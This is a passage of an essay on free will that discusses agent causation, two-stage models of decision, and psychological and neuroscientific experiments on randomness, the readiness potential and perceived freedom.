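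This seems wrong. A host who gives each of a thousand guests a 0.51 probability of coming should expect about 510 of them, even though the guests decide for themselves. The host's probabilities may partly reflect ignorance, while O'Connor's are supposed to be objective, but both add up the same way. This doesn't explain why a free agent would have an objective probability of 0.51, which is a harder question.

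Randolph Clarke gives reasons a larger role in causing choices. In *Toward a Credible Agent-Causal Account of Free Will* (1993) and later work, he combines causation by the agent with causation by events. When Alice tells the truth, her wish to keep her promise causes her choice without determining it, as event-causal libertarians say, and Alice causes it too. Clarke suggests that laws of nature could ensure that an agent with this power and suitable events in her only ever cause a choice together.

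This explains how Alice can act for a reason. But the event-causal half of the account already explained that, and Franklin would say it already gave her control. Clarke needs Alice's own contribution to mean that she makes a reason prevail, rather than that it just happens to prevail.

### Replaying the choice with an agent in it

Van Inwagen thinks that adding an agent changes nothing. In Speaks's version of the argument, a brain event called LIE would determine that Alice lies, and another called TRUTH would determine that she tells the truth. Alice causes whichever event occurs. The rollback argument then applies to these brain events instead of to the choice. If the replays show that TRUTH was random, then Alice's telling the truth was random too, because TRUTH determined it.

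Peped quotes a later version in which a woman called Marie causes the crucial brain event in 30 per cent of the replays. Van Inwagen concludes that even if agent causation precedes every voluntary act, it does not remove "the prima facie impossibility of an undetermined free act".

Meghan Griffith replied in *Does Free Will Remain a Mystery?* (2005) that van Inwagen overlooks some forms of the agent-causal view and, more importantly, misunderstands the problem of chance. She argues that agent causation does much to solve the problem once it is properly understood. One natural reading is that chance threatens freedom when nobody controls which outcome occurs, not merely when more than one outcome is possible. Bernáth and Tőzsér illustrate the difference with a tiny die in the brain. Many event-causal libertarians could accept that a free decision is the die coming to rest, provided that the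 right desires and beliefs caused the roll. Agent-causal libertarians would call the decision free only if the agent herself stopped the die.

Griffith's reply is good. If Marie really causes the brain event in 30 per cent of the replays, the variation between replays doesn't show that nobody controlled any of them. Agent-causal libertarians think that causing the event *is* her exercise of control, so if van Inwagen asked whether it was up to her that she caused it, they wouldn't need to find another act by which she controls it. Griffith's *Why Agent-Caused Actions Are Not Lucky* (2010) argues that agent-causal theories can answer the charge of luck and that event-causal theories can't.

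All of this depends on Marie causing the event. The replays cannot rule this out, but observers would see the same thing if the event sometimes occurred by itself.

### Why would free agents match the odds?

Pereboom grants that agent causes would have the control that free will requires. But as *Precis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* explains, he objects that we can't reconcile them with our best physical theories.

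Suppose that physics gives some event in Alice's brain a probability of 0.32, that she will lie if it occurs, and that the same is true in 1,000 similar cases. The expected number of lies, and the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from that number, are

$$1{,}000 \times 0.32 = 320 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.32 \times 0.68} \approx 15$$

About two thirds of such series would contain between 305 and 335 lies, and about 95 per cent between 290 and 350. But if it is up to Alice whether the brain event occurs, and her power is independent of the physical laws, she could just as well lie 100 or 500 times. Under those laws, 500 lies would be practically impossible, at about 12 standard deviations above the mean. Pereboom argues that it would be a wild coincidence if free agents kept matching such figures in this series and every other.

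To fit the physics, Alice's choices would have to match the average of a random device's results and also vary in the same way as those results. If she made sure that she lied exactly 32 times in every hundred cases, she would always lie 320 times in every thousand, and her totals would vary too little.

Pereboom thinks that deterministic laws would create the same problem in a simpler form, because every free choice would have to coincide with the one outcome that the laws allowed. *Taming Pereboom's Wild Coincidences* (2023) defends his argument as applied to deterministic laws but concludes that it fails for statistical ones. A single deviant choice would break a deterministic law, whereas a statistical law is compatible with any single choice Alice makes. Still, if she lied 500 times in 1,000, we would suspect that the probability had never been 0.32, so agent-causal libertarians should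 address long-run frequencies.

They could say that Alice's reasons shape the probabilities. Bernáth and Tőzsér think this gives O'Connor a good chance of answering Pereboom, although they reject O'Connor's view on other grounds. The microscopic states that give lying a probability of 0.32 may help make up Alice's power to choose. If so, 0.32 is a physical measure of how tempted she is to lie, rather than a quota that the particles impose on her from outside. That would explain why people who are mildly tempted to do something do it less than half the time.

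Clarke can go further, because on his view the laws already cover the agent's contribution. Alice has no independent power whose effects would have to match those laws, so there is no coincidence to explain. But the same laws would predict the same 320 lies, give or take 15, in a world where events alone caused everything, so no count of people's choices could ever be evidence that agents were causing them.

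Another reply is that the probability of a choice changes from one occasion to the next, depending on what the person has done in the meantime. This is surely true of people, but it doesn't answer Pereboom's objection. Suppose the probability that Alice lies is 0.12 in 500 cases and 0.52 in the other 500. The expected total is 60 + 260 = 320 lies, with a standard deviation of about 13. As long as each choice has some probability just before Alice makes it, the physics predicts a total, and Pereboom can ask why her choices would match it.

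Libertarians could avoid the question by accepting Buchak's suggestion that free acts have no probabilities. Alice's choices would then have no probability to match. But if every event in her brain has a probability, and one of those events makes her lie, her lie has a probability too. So these libertarians have to hold that physics is incomplete where people make choices. Nobody has shown that physics is complete there, but there is no sign that matter behaves differently in brains than elsewhere.

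### The whole organism as the cause

Some scientists think agent causation needs nothing foreign to biology. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, list eight features that could together make a whole organism, and not just something inside it, the cause of what it does:

- it keeps itself physically distinct from its surroundings
- it persists through time
- it generates activity of its own
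- its parts work as an integrated whole
- its microscopic state does not fix what happens next
- the same large-scale pattern in it can take many microscopic forms
- evolution and learning have shaped how it responds
- things can be good or bad for it

Each of these is a matter of degree, and Potter and Mitchell consider agent causation necessary for free will but not sufficient.

Even a bacterium has something of this integration. In a simple account of how it swims towards food, a receptor detects the food and starts a chain of chemical signals that ends at the flagellum, the whip-like tail that drives the cell. But the cell's metabolic state and other conditions, such as temperature and acidity, alter how the chain works. Potter and Mitchell infer that the whole cell regulates its behaviour, rather than just being the place where the chain happens, and that experimenters see a separate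 chain only because they hold the rest of the cell constant.

Large-scale patterns matter in a similar way. A neuron typically fires if enough signals reach it within a short time, and their exact timing often makes no difference. Suppose a pattern of activity makes Alice tell the truth, and would have done so even if some of its microscopic details had been different. Then she told the truth because of the pattern rather than those details. List made much the same argument about the intention to vote.

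The remaining step is to show that physics leaves something for the whole organism to settle. Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Reframing the Free Will Debate* that the universe is not deterministic. In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, a doctoral thesis that includes a chapter on luck written with Mitchell, Potter (2025) argues that the brain's components are noisy all the time, rather than running like clockwork until a stray quantum event interrupts them. In this account, the brain's microscopic state leaves open a range of things it could do next. The brain's organization then narrows that range, much as a program constrains the flow of electrons in a computer without breaking any law of physics.

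Potter applies this to a woman who has good reasons to go on holiday to Hawaii and equally good ones to go to Colorado. As she deliberates, she gives each reason its weight rather than discovering it. Evidence for the options builds up in competing processes across her brain until one process reaches a threshold. All her reasons play a part, and her decision is the whole system settling into a new state. Potter argues that the woman therefore doesn't "disappear" from her decision, and that her deliberation explains why she chose Hawaii rather than Colorado.

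This is a more realistic picture of deciding than a single brain event with a person behind it. But Potter accepts that the deliberation would go somewhat differently if we replayed it. In some replays she might well give the beach less weight and choose Colorado, and Mele could then ask why the weights differed.

Potter also denies that the woman's choice has an objective probability before she deliberates, because people face endlessly varied situations and no brain could store a probability for every possible response to each. No brain could, but a thing can have a probability without storing it. An atom contains no record of its half-life. Potter and Mitchell wrote in 2022 that quantum theory gives a distribution of probabilities for how any system will develop, and it is not clear why the woman's brain should be an exception. If it isn't, they would do better to answer Pereboom as O'Connor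 can, by saying that the organism is made of the matter whose probabilities physics describes and so has no separate power that needs to match them.

*The Disutility of Indeterminism* (2025), a commentary on Potter and Mitchell's work, accepts that organisms have robust causal powers but denies that indeterminism makes their choices any more up to them. On Potter and Mitchell's own account, an organism gains control by constraining the noise in its parts. The commentary assumes that controlling a choice means necessitating it, which no libertarian would accept, but its main criticism doesn't need this assumption. A program constrains electrons just as well in a deterministic computer. Potter and Mitchell believe that large-scale causes need the microscopic laws to leave some outcomes open. Yet their argument about patterns doesn't require this, because it can be true in a deterministic brain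 that a different microscopic version of the same pattern would have led to the same action.

Potter also leaves open whether Chisholm's unmoved mover is compatible with science. In the naturalized theory, when we say the woman causes her choice, we are describing a process that goes on in her, takes time and has parts. Someone who thinks only events cause things could accept most of that.

### An explanation or a name?

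Chisholm saw that the main difficulty with his theory is explaining how a man's causing a brain event differs from the event just happening, if no change in the man brings it about. He answers that the man caused the event in one case and not in the other, though even when he caused it, "there was nothing that he did to cause it".

He defends this by pointing out that causation between events is no clearer. If someone asks how causing an event differs from merely coming before it, we can only say that in one case the earlier event was the cause. He also follows Reid in suggesting that we get the idea of a cause from experiencing our own power to produce effects.

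The comparison helps Chisholm less than he thinks. Even if we can't define what a flood does to a dam, we can tell that floods break dams, because weak dams tend to fail in a flood and stand otherwise. Alice is there whether she lies or tells the truth, and she was there a minute earlier when she did neither. Her presence therefore doesn't make one choice more likely than the other, whereas a flood makes a weak dam more likely to break. We do experience ourselves as producing our actions, but we might have the same experience if something had determined them.

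Hist-Analytic's *Anscombe's Critique of Chisholm's Theory of Agency* discusses a similar point made by Anscombe. Suppose a man tries to raise his arm, not knowing it is anaesthetized. The usual nerve fibres fire but the arm stays down. Anscombe thought the only reason to say he made the fibres fire, in Chisholm's sense, is that their firing was connected with his wanting or trying to raise his arm. But we can just as easily describe this connection as one event leading to another.

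Agent causation gives libertarians a direct answer to the case of Clara and the Mini-randomizer. Clara causes her choice when the device fails, but not when it works. This is the kind of difference Shabo asked for, since it concerns her power to settle what she does. But Shabo also predicted that no theory of free action would remove the mystery, "not without securing free will into the bargain". Agent-causal libertarians secure free will by treating the power to settle a choice as a basic fact about people. They can describe how a free choice would differ from a random event, but they can't explain how anyone comes to have this power or how we could detect it.

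So the theory mostly names the difference, but this is still useful because it shows that someone could, without contradiction, control a choice that nothing earlier determined. Critics who think every undetermined choice must be random can't just point out that the choice was undetermined. They have to argue, as Pereboom does, that people are not causes of this kind. Libertarians are also not the only philosophers who appeal to agent causation. According to *No Easy Compatibilism*, Ned Markosian uses it to defend the view that free will is compatible with determinism. If he is right, Alice could cause her choice even if the past and the laws of nature had made it inevitable.

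## Can chance play a useful part in a free decision?

Agent-causal libertarians say that people have a special power to settle undetermined choices. Two-stage models try to do without this power by placing chance earlier in the process. Chance first helps to produce the options or considerations that occur to someone, who then selects among them for reasons. The decision as a whole is undetermined, but the final selection isn't left to chance.

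### From James to Dennett

In *The Dilemma Of Determinism* (1884), William James told a Harvard audience that it was a matter of chance whether he would walk home along Divinity Avenue or Oxford Street. More than a century before van Inwagen's replays, he imagined the powers governing the universe wiping out ten minutes, putting him back at the door and letting him choose again. If he took the other street the second time, nobody comparing the two walks could tell which was rational and which was an accident. James thought "chance" was a purely negative word, meaning only that nothing guaranteed an event in advance, so a chance event could still make perfect sense.

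Doyle (2010), in *Jamesian Free Will, the Two-Stage Model of William James*, credits James with the first two-stage model. This fits James's 1880 claim that new ideas begin as random images in an unstable brain, much as variations arise in Darwin's theory before natural selection preserves or eliminates them. It fits the lecture less well, because both streets were already there and James called his choice between them a matter of chance.

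Daniel Dennett worked out a model of this kind in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978), although he was a compatibilist. He took the idea from the poet Paul Valéry, who said that it takes two to invent anything, one to make up combinations and the other to choose. In Dennett's example, Jones has a week to decide between a job at the University of Chicago and one at Swarthmore. Six considerations occur to her, such as the salaries and the teaching loads, and they lead her to choose Swarthmore. After phoning to accept, she thinks of a seventh that would have made her choose Chicago. If it was undetermined whether she would think of it in time, her choice was undetermined too, yet she would have had a good argument for either choice.

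Dennett gives several reasons for taking the model seriously. People have to decide before they can consider everything, so a partly random search may be an efficient way to think. Moral education can make some considerations more likely to occur to a person without guaranteeing that they will. The model also helps explain why we feel that we author our decisions. We take more credit for constructing a geometry proof than for finishing a long division, even if thousands of schoolchildren have found the same proof, because constructing it requires us to recognize a good idea when it occurs to us.

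Dennett thinks that if indeterminism belongs anywhere in a decision, it belongs before the person has finished weighing things up. Nobody could want a coin toss to come between the final assessment and the action, which was Hobart's complaint about chance.

Alfred Mele later developed a similar account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his view, it may be undetermined which of someone's beliefs come to mind while she deliberates, but her judgement about what is best can then determine her decision. Mele limits the chance to cases where she wouldn't control whether a belief came to mind even if determinism were true, so she loses little or no control over what she does. She gains what he calls ultimate control, because events outside her are not enough to cause the decision at any time before she makes it.

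### Does it have to be real chance?

Dennett ends by doubting that the model needs indeterminism. A programmer who wants a random supply of candidates needs only a sequence with no obvious pattern, and a pseudorandom generator can provide one. The model would have worked just as well if what Jones had for breakfast had determined whether the seventh consideration occurred to her.

Doyle replies in *Daniel Dennett's Compatibilism*, on his Information Philosopher website, that real chance is needed to break the causal chain from the distant past to the decision. Chance would break the chain, but this helps Jones only if a determined choice would not have been free, which Dennett denies. Jones doesn't judge considerations any better when they come from an undetermined source. Doyle says Dennett does accept that real randomness is better for sending secret messages, since an eavesdropper who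 discovered the rule behind a pseudorandom sequence could decode them.

Information Philosopher's *Robert Kane's Libertarianism* reports that in 1985 Kane called two-stage models a "significant piece" of the puzzle but did not think they were enough for moral decisions. His worry is that Jones does not control which chance thoughts come to mind. She has some control over what she does with them, but by then her existing desires and beliefs determine the result.

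Suppose there was a 0.3 probability that the seventh consideration would occur to Jones in time. In a thousand replays, she would choose Chicago about 300 times. We could even give the contrastive explanation that critics of libertarianism ask for, because she chooses Chicago only in the replays where she thinks of the seventh consideration. But whether she thinks of it isn't up to her, so this explains why her choices differ without showing that she settles which one she makes.

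McCall and Lowe argue that the rollback argument wrongly puts the indeterminism in a single act of choice rather than in the continuing process of deliberation. Moving it into deliberation means that Jones's decision doesn't end in a coin toss, but the replays can still differ because of something she didn't control.

The encyclopedia raises a related problem for Mele's account, which has to reject a principle that incompatibilists usually accept. The principle is much like van Inwagen's Beta. It implies that if it isn't up to Jones whether a thought occurs to her, and it isn't up to her whether that thought would lead her to choose Chicago, then it isn't up to her whether she chooses Chicago. A libertarian who rejects this principle has less reason to think that determinism threatens free will.

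In *Deliberating Deliberative Libertarian Views*, Carter defends two-stage models against Kane. In one example, John is hurrying to a job interview when he sees an elderly woman who needs help crossing the street. A memory of his grandmother happens to come to mind, he judges that he ought to help, and he helps. Kane would say that the memory can only incline John towards helping, and that his choice must stay open until he makes it. Carter supposes that two seconds pass between the judgement and the choice, and asks what two more seconds of indeterminism could add.

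The two seconds add no control by themselves. But Kane thinks that John could use them to make one set of reasons prevail, whereas in the two-stage model everything may already be settled by the time John has formed his judgement. Carter shows that Kane needs an account of what John does in those two seconds. Kane offers his theory of efforts, to which there are objections.

People have some influence over what occurs to them. Jones could have made a list, asked a friend or used the whole week. Dennett's last reason for his model is that we take responsibility for deciding to stop deliberating. If Jones had stopped after five minutes, we could reasonably call her careless. But thinking longer would have made the seventh consideration more likely to occur to her, and would not have guaranteed it. She could not have decided to think of it without already having it in mind.

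### Using a random generator

Calude and colleagues also define free choice in two stages, first open options and then full control. They argue that randomness does not conflict with this control, because randomness is something an agent uses. Suppose Alice has two options and a generator that produces 0 or 1. She could

- run the generator and ignore the result
- treat the result as advice and then make up her own mind
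- let the result determine whether she decides for herself or follows a second result
- do whatever the first result indicates.

In the first two cases, Alice still makes the final decision, and the generator threatens her freedom no more than a friend's advice would. In the fourth case, and sometimes in the third, she gives up the final decision, as she would if she asked another person to decide for her. Calude and his colleagues conclude that handing a decision to a generator affects her freedom in the same way as handing it to a person.

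This is convincing about coins and dice, but it doesn't answer the traditional worry. Someone who consults a generator has already decided how to use it, but critics of libertarianism suspect that undetermined deciding is itself a random process. Alice can't treat her own deciding as advice and then make up her mind about it. Calude and his colleagues complain that nobody has explained how a choice could be random enough to remove control, yet Shabo's Mini-randomizer seems to be an example of such a choice. They also assume that full control is possible, and say that their conclusion holds only if free will is possible.

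### Rounding a decision up or down

Palmer gives chance a different job. His model is based on stochastic rounding, a technique for computers that store numbers with little precision. If $Z$ lies between two numbers $Z_a$ and $Z_b$ that the computer can store, it rounds up to $Z_b$ with probability

$$\frac{Z - Z_a}{Z_b - Z_a}$$

and otherwise down to $Z_a$. If the computer can store only 0 and 1, the probability of rounding up is just the number itself. A value of 0.9 becomes 1 nine times in ten, and a value of 0.5 goes either way equally often. The noise therefore decides close cases and has little effect on clear ones.

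Stochastic rounding has an advantage because its errors tend to cancel out. For example, a thousand values of 0.4 add up to 400. Ordinary rounding turns each into 0, so the total is 0, while stochastic rounding gives a total of about 400, with a standard deviation of about 15.

Palmer proposes that people make decisions in a similar way. Suppose you have been offered a job overseas, and 40 per cent of the times you think it over, you conclude that you should accept. When the phone rings and you have to answer, your brain sets a control value of about 0.4, and noise then determines whether you accept. You exercise control by setting this value, a partly conscious process that draws on past experience. You have complete control over the result if the value is 0 or 1, and none if it is 0.5.

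Palmer calls the model deterministic because the noise comes from physical details smaller than about $10^{-35}$ metres, and these details determine the result. He suggests that the universe does not contain them from the beginning, and that they enter the physics only when needed. But if nothing earlier fixes these details, the past and the laws of nature do not fix a single future, and the model seems to be indeterministic in the usual sense. Whether the model is deterministic does not matter much for control, since nobody can choose the details either way.

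The writer Sam Harris asked how having a second cup of coffee could be an exercise of free will if a random release of neurotransmitters caused it. Palmer answers that this describes someone who doesn't care whether they have another cup, and whose control value is 0.5. Someone who really wanted one might have a value of 0.9. Palmer says they should be surprised on the one occasion in ten when they went without, but would probably find a way to justify it.

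The person would be inventing that justification, because they had weighed the matter and favoured coffee before noise produced the opposite result. Palmer puts the noise after the weighing, exactly where Dennett thought nobody could want it. So setting the odds is not the same as making the choice. The difference shrinks as the probability approaches 0 or 1, but only because noise then has less effect on the outcome.

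It is also doubtful that the method is as rational as Palmer believes. He says that if we estimate a 40 per cent probability that an option is the better one, it is rational to take it 40 per cent of the time. Suppose there are two options and all that matters is picking the better one. Someone who follows this advice will be right with probability

$$0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.52$$

whereas someone who always takes the more promising option will be right with probability 0.6. Rounding errors cancel out in a sum, but a bad job does not cancel out a missed opportunity. Palmer has a better argument when trying the less promising option teaches us something, since people who never take risks may never learn what they are missing.

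Palmer's account of responsibility is harder to accept. He says that a four-year-old who fires his father's gun has a control value close to 1, because the child knows too little to hesitate, and that the child is not responsible. A man who kills a stranger for fun is responsible because we assume he understood the consequences, which would have put his control value well below 1. But a murderer could understand the consequences perfectly and still be certain to fire, and he would be no less guilty than one who hesitated. The child's ignorance excuses him, whatever his control value.

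### Choosing to randomize and choosing at random

Palmer's model is most attractive when delay is harmful and nothing favours either option, for example when an animal has two equally good escape routes from a predator. The traditional example is Buridan's ass, which is equally hungry and thirsty, stands midway between food and water, and dies because it has no reason to go to one first. The ass does have an excellent reason to go somewhere, so a random nudge towards either one would save its life.

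Dennett imagines a shopper facing several hundred identical cans of tomato soup. An undetermined event in the nervous system might determine which can the shopper reaches for. The shopper has decided for a reason to buy this kind of soup, and only the particular can is left to chance. Chance does no harm here, but it gives libertarians little. Dennett asks what use it is to be free to choose this can but not free to choose between buying it and stealing it.

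Unlike the shopper, who picks a can at random without deciding to use a random method, someone who tosses a coin does decide to use one, usually for a reason. Natalia, who had to choose between two equally good candidates for a job, could have tossed a coin instead of being swayed by a blue shirt. She would then have decided for reasons that both candidates were suitable, that a toss was a fair way to choose between them and that she would abide by the result. Only which of the two got the job would have been left to chance. If she saw the result, felt disappointed and hired the other candidate, she would have been using the coin as advice.

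Randomizing can also be a bad choice. If Alice tosses a coin to decide whether to lie to her friend, she sets aside her promise and her friend's feelings, which ought to guide her. We could criticize her for tossing the coin even if the result led her to tell the truth.

In matching pennies, a person can have a good reason to randomize without being indifferent to the outcome. Alice and an opponent each show one side of a coin at the same time. Alice wins a penny if the sides match and loses one if they don't. If she shows heads with probability $p$, her average gain per round is

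$$2p - 1 \text{ if the opponent shows heads}, \qquad 1 - 2p \text{ if the opponent shows tails}$$

Unless $p$ is one half, one of these is negative, and an opponent who knows her habits can exploit that. If she shows heads 60 per cent of the time, the opponent can always show tails and win a fifth of a penny per round on average. If she plays each side half the time, unpredictably, no opponent can expect to win anything.

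Alternating heads and tails would give the right proportions, but the opponent would soon notice the pattern. A pseudorandom generator would do better, but if the opponent worked out its rule and seed, Alice would lose every round. As with the eavesdropper, an undetermined source is more useful here than a deterministic one.

Alice has a reason to show each side half the time and to follow whatever method she uses to do it. Chance determines which side she shows in a particular round. She has no further reason to show heads in that round, and if she did, an opponent who guessed it could exploit it.

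A machine that tossed a fair coin would be just as safe from exploitation. But Alice adopted the strategy because she understood the game, and she can also abandon it for a reason. If she notices that her opponent shows tails too often, she can show tails more often too.

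## How random are people's choices, and do people take randomness for freedom?

Alice protects herself at matching pennies by being hard to predict. Anyone watching would find her less mechanical than a player who alternated heads and tails, and might conclude that she was choosing more freely. Psychologists have tested whether people draw this conclusion about others and themselves.

### Random key presses and random aliens

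Ebert and Wegner (2011), in *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will*, asked 249 members of a Harvard study pool to complete 100 trials on a computer. On each trial, the letter P or Q appeared and the participant pressed that key. For some people the letters alternated, and for others the computer picked each one at random. Participants then rated how much choice they had felt, on a scale from 1 to 5. After the researchers excluded 35 people, mostly for contradictory answers, the average rating was 3.81 in the random group and 3.41 in the alternating group.

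The effect was modest, as the order of the letters accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in the ratings. It was as large among participants who doubted that people have free will as among those who believed that they do.

Some of the effect may reflect accurate judgments. Of the four statements participants rated, one was about whether they could have pressed a different key, and another was about whether each press was the unavoidable product of earlier events. When letters alternate, each letter does determine the next, so people could notice this without confusing randomness with freedom. The other two were directly about choosing freely and having no choice. The random group scored higher on these too, but the difference was not statistically significant either among participants who saw a preview of each key press or among those who didn't.

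Ebert and Wegner assume that nobody in either group was free, because the prompts told everyone what to press. But the participants could have ignored the prompts, and most philosophers would say that a person can follow an instruction freely. Even the alternating group's average was above the middle of the scale.

In a second experiment, Ebert and Wegner asked 299 people online to imagine that scientists had discovered life on another planet. Each "alien" was a small triangle that moved forwards, turned and rested. One kind repeated the same series of nine actions seven times, while the other shuffled the nine actions into a new order each time. On average, people rated the shuffling alien 3.36 for free choice and the repetitive one 2.76. They also rated the shuffling alien as more thoughtful, but not significantly more alive, intentional or intelligent.

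Another 103 people saw the aliens on a map. They learned that the aliens travelled only on flat ground, shown in white, and the white area covered exactly the places each alien would visit. Participants understood this restriction but still rated the shuffling alien 3.26 and the repetitive one 2.67. Ebert and Wegner conclude that people saw more freedom in random behaviour even when the surroundings had largely produced it.

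This conclusion is a little too strong. The map showed where an alien could go but not when it would turn or rest, and a prisoner who can't leave a cell can still choose which corner to sit in. In the version with the map, participants also thought both aliens would be about equally responsible for harming somebody.

Nobody watching the triangles could tell whether the shuffled moves were random or pseudorandom. Ebert and Wegner expect sufficiently complicated deterministic behaviour to look free as well. They think an action must also make sense in its setting to seem free, and they don't claim that randomness is either necessary or sufficient.

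The experiments therefore show that people use randomness as a sign of freedom, which doesn't mean they think freedom is randomness. Many people likewise treat looking away as a sign of lying without thinking that lying consists in looking away.

People judge whether choices are voluntary by more than their unpredictability. Neuringer, Jensen and Piff (2007) showed participants the choices of computer-generated "actors" whose options brought rewards at different rates. Some actors nearly always took the option with the highest rate, others spread their choices almost evenly, and others chose each option roughly in proportion to the rewards it brought. Participants thought the last group's choices were most like a real person's voluntary choices, as long as their order was unpredictable. They were apparently looking for variation that was related to the rewards.

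People also feel that they willed their actions more when they have a reason to choose. In Pech, Caspar and colleagues (2025), *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition*, 50 people played a game in which some choices earned money and others earned nothing. Their ratings of how far they had willed their actions averaged about 75 for rewarded choices and 70 for unrewarded ones. Pech and colleagues also cite a 2015 study in which people did not report feeling freer when their decisions involved more alternatives or more uncertainty.

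### How random are free choices?

Allefeld, Soon and colleagues (2013), in *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks*, analysed the choices from two earlier brain-scanning experiments. In one, 12 people repeatedly chose between a left and a right button. In the other, 17 people chose between adding and subtracting numbers. The researchers calculated the entropy rate, which is how uncertain the next choice is, on average, for someone who knows the previous ones. A fair coin has an entropy rate of 1 bit per choice. The rate was 0.940 for the buttons and 0.965 for the arithmetic, and individual participants ranged from 0.767 to 0.980.

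Entropy falls only slowly as probabilities become unequal, so these participants' choices could be predictable even though their entropy was close to that of coin flips. The participants switched from their previous choice 64.7 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 59.5 per cent in the second, whereas a fair coin switches half the time. Allefeld and colleagues could predict the next choice from the previous one alone with 64 per cent accuracy in the first experiment and 62 per cent in the second. At matching pennies, an opponent who always bet on a switch would win an average of nearly a third of a penny per round from someone who switched 64.7 per cent of the time.

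The bias is easier to see in long runs. Once a coin has started a run of heads or tails, the run has a 1 in 16 chance of lasting at least five tosses. For someone who repeats a choice with a constant probability of 0.353, the chance is

$$0.353^4 \approx 0.016$$

or about 1 in 64. Psychologists have known for a long time that people are poor at producing random sequences, and avoiding long runs is one of their most common mistakes.

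Even these figures may overstate how random people's choices generally are. The researchers had selected participants partly for choosing both options about equally often in a pilot test. The tasks also gave participants no reason to prefer the left button or the right, so we would learn little from them about how people choose a career.

### Learning to be unpredictable

The psychologist Allen Neuringer showed that people can overcome these biases. In a 1986 experiment, people typed long series of two digits and received feedback on several statistical measures of randomness. With practice, they learned to produce series that were indistinguishable from a computer's random numbers on those measures.

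In 1985, Page and Neuringer trained pigeons to vary their behaviour. A pigeon made a sequence of eight pecks on two keys, and in the most demanding condition it got food only if the sequence differed from each of its previous 50. The pigeons varied their sequences a great deal, but they varied them much less when they received food just as often regardless of the sequence.

So an animal can adjust how variable its behaviour is in response to rewards, much as it can learn to peck harder or faster. Unpredictable behaviour can therefore still be under the animal's control. But the animal is controlling how much its behaviour varies overall. The pigeon's reason to do something new doesn't explain why it pecks left, left, right rather than right, left, right.

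On 30 November 2016, the BIG Bell Test had about 100,000 people play an online game that encouraged them to enter zeros and ones quickly and unpredictably. They supplied more than 97 million digits, which laboratories on five continents used to choose the settings for 13 physics experiments. A habit of switching too often between zero and one would not connect the players' digits with the particles, so the players didn't have to be as random as coins. The results contradicted local realism, the kind of theory that Bell's inequality is used to test, but they could not show that the players had free will.

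### Giving to charity and pressing a button

People become much more predictable when they care about the result. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) recruited 20 people who were active in their communities and analysed the data from 18. Each person rated 50 charities and campaigning organizations, some on opposite sides of disputes such as abortion and gun control. They then saw pairs of these causes and pressed a key for one of them, 360 times.

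In half of the trials, participants chose which organization might receive $1,000. In the other half, both organizations might receive $500 whichever key the participant pressed. The donations were real, though the researchers used a lottery to determine which ones to pay. Participants saw the same kind of display and made the same movements in both conditions, but their choice affected the donations only in the first. Maoz and colleagues call decisions in the first condition deliberate and those in the second arbitrary.

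The last column of this table gives the entropy calculated from their averages. It shows roughly how uncertain a choice would remain for someone who knew the participant's earlier ratings.

| Decision | Difference in ratings | Average time (seconds) | Choices matching the ratings | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate, easy | 4 points or more | 2.13 | 99% | 0.08 |
| Deliberate, hard | 1 point | 2.52 | 83% | 0.66 |
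| Arbitrary, easy | 4 points or more | 0.98 | 54% | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary, hard | 1 point | 1.00 | 49% | 1.00 |

The same people were almost perfectly predictable when they were supporting a cause they much preferred, and about as unpredictable as a coin toss when nothing depended on their choices. They would have more free will in the second case by Georgiev's measure, although nobody would praise or blame them for those key presses.

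The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. A slow signal called the readiness potential builds up near the top of the head for about a second or more before people move spontaneously. In the 1980s, Benjamin Libet found that this signal begins before the moment when people say they decided to move. Some scientists concluded that the brain decides unconsciously and that the feeling of deciding freely is an illusion.

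Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential before arbitrary decisions, but it was absent or much weaker before deliberate ones. Its average slope was about seven times as steep before arbitrary decisions. Another signal, associated with preparing to move one hand rather than the other, was about the same before both kinds of decision. If the readiness potential marked every unconscious decision to move, it should have appeared before the deliberate decisions too.

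Even the hard decisions were not quite the torn decisions that interest Balaguer and Kane, in which someone has strong and evenly balanced reasons on both sides. The participants had usually rated one cause slightly higher, and they chose it five times in six. The experiment compares choices made for a reason with choices made for none, so it doesn't show what happens when people are torn.

### The readiness potential as accumulated noise

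Maoz and colleagues explain their results with an idea that the neuroscientist Aaron Schurger and others proposed in 2012. Suppose that a level of activity in the brain, $x$, starts at zero and changes at each short step of time:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + I - kx + c\,\xi$$

Here $I$ is a constant push that comes from having agreed to move at some point, $k$ is the rate at which activity leaks away, and $\xi$ is a random number scaled by $c$. The person moves when the activity $x$ reaches a threshold. The push brings the activity close to it, and the accumulated noise helps determine when the activity crosses.

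To measure the readiness potential, researchers align many recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity before it. In this model, the average rises smoothly even if no single recording does. Similarly, if many gamblers play a fair game and we average their money over the half hour before each first reaches £100, the average climbs towards £100, even though nothing happened at the start of that half hour to make them win. The start of the readiness potential, too, need not be the moment when the brain decides.

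Maoz and colleagues added a second process, which compares the values of the options. In their model, this process settles deliberate decisions, and the noisy process settles arbitrary ones. If they are right, chance, or something that looks like chance, plays a large part when people press buttons for no reason and a much smaller part when they give money to causes they believe in. Arbitrary presses would then resemble the choice facing Buridan's ass.

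Later work has made this division harder to defend. Pech and colleagues, including Maoz, studied a game in which the readiness potential was stronger before rewarded decisions than before arbitrary ones, although the statistical evidence was modest. They point out that the players earned money for themselves rather than for charity, squeezed handgrips instead of pressing keys, and had to wait at least a second before responding. Any of these differences might matter. Three other studies had found no significant difference between meaningful and trivial decisions, though one of them, which compared a 192-metre bungee jump with a one-metre jump, had only two participants.

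The noise account has some recent support. In *Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025), people pressed a key whenever they liked, but a tone sometimes told them to stop and say whether they had been preparing to move. The readiness potential before the tone was no larger when they said yes than when they said no, but it was larger when the tone came too late for them to stop. Gavenas and colleagues compared several models and found that accumulated noise fitted best, assuming people based their answers on their brain activity just after the tone. The other models would also fit if the answers had nothing to do with the readiness potential, so this is not decisive evidence for noise.

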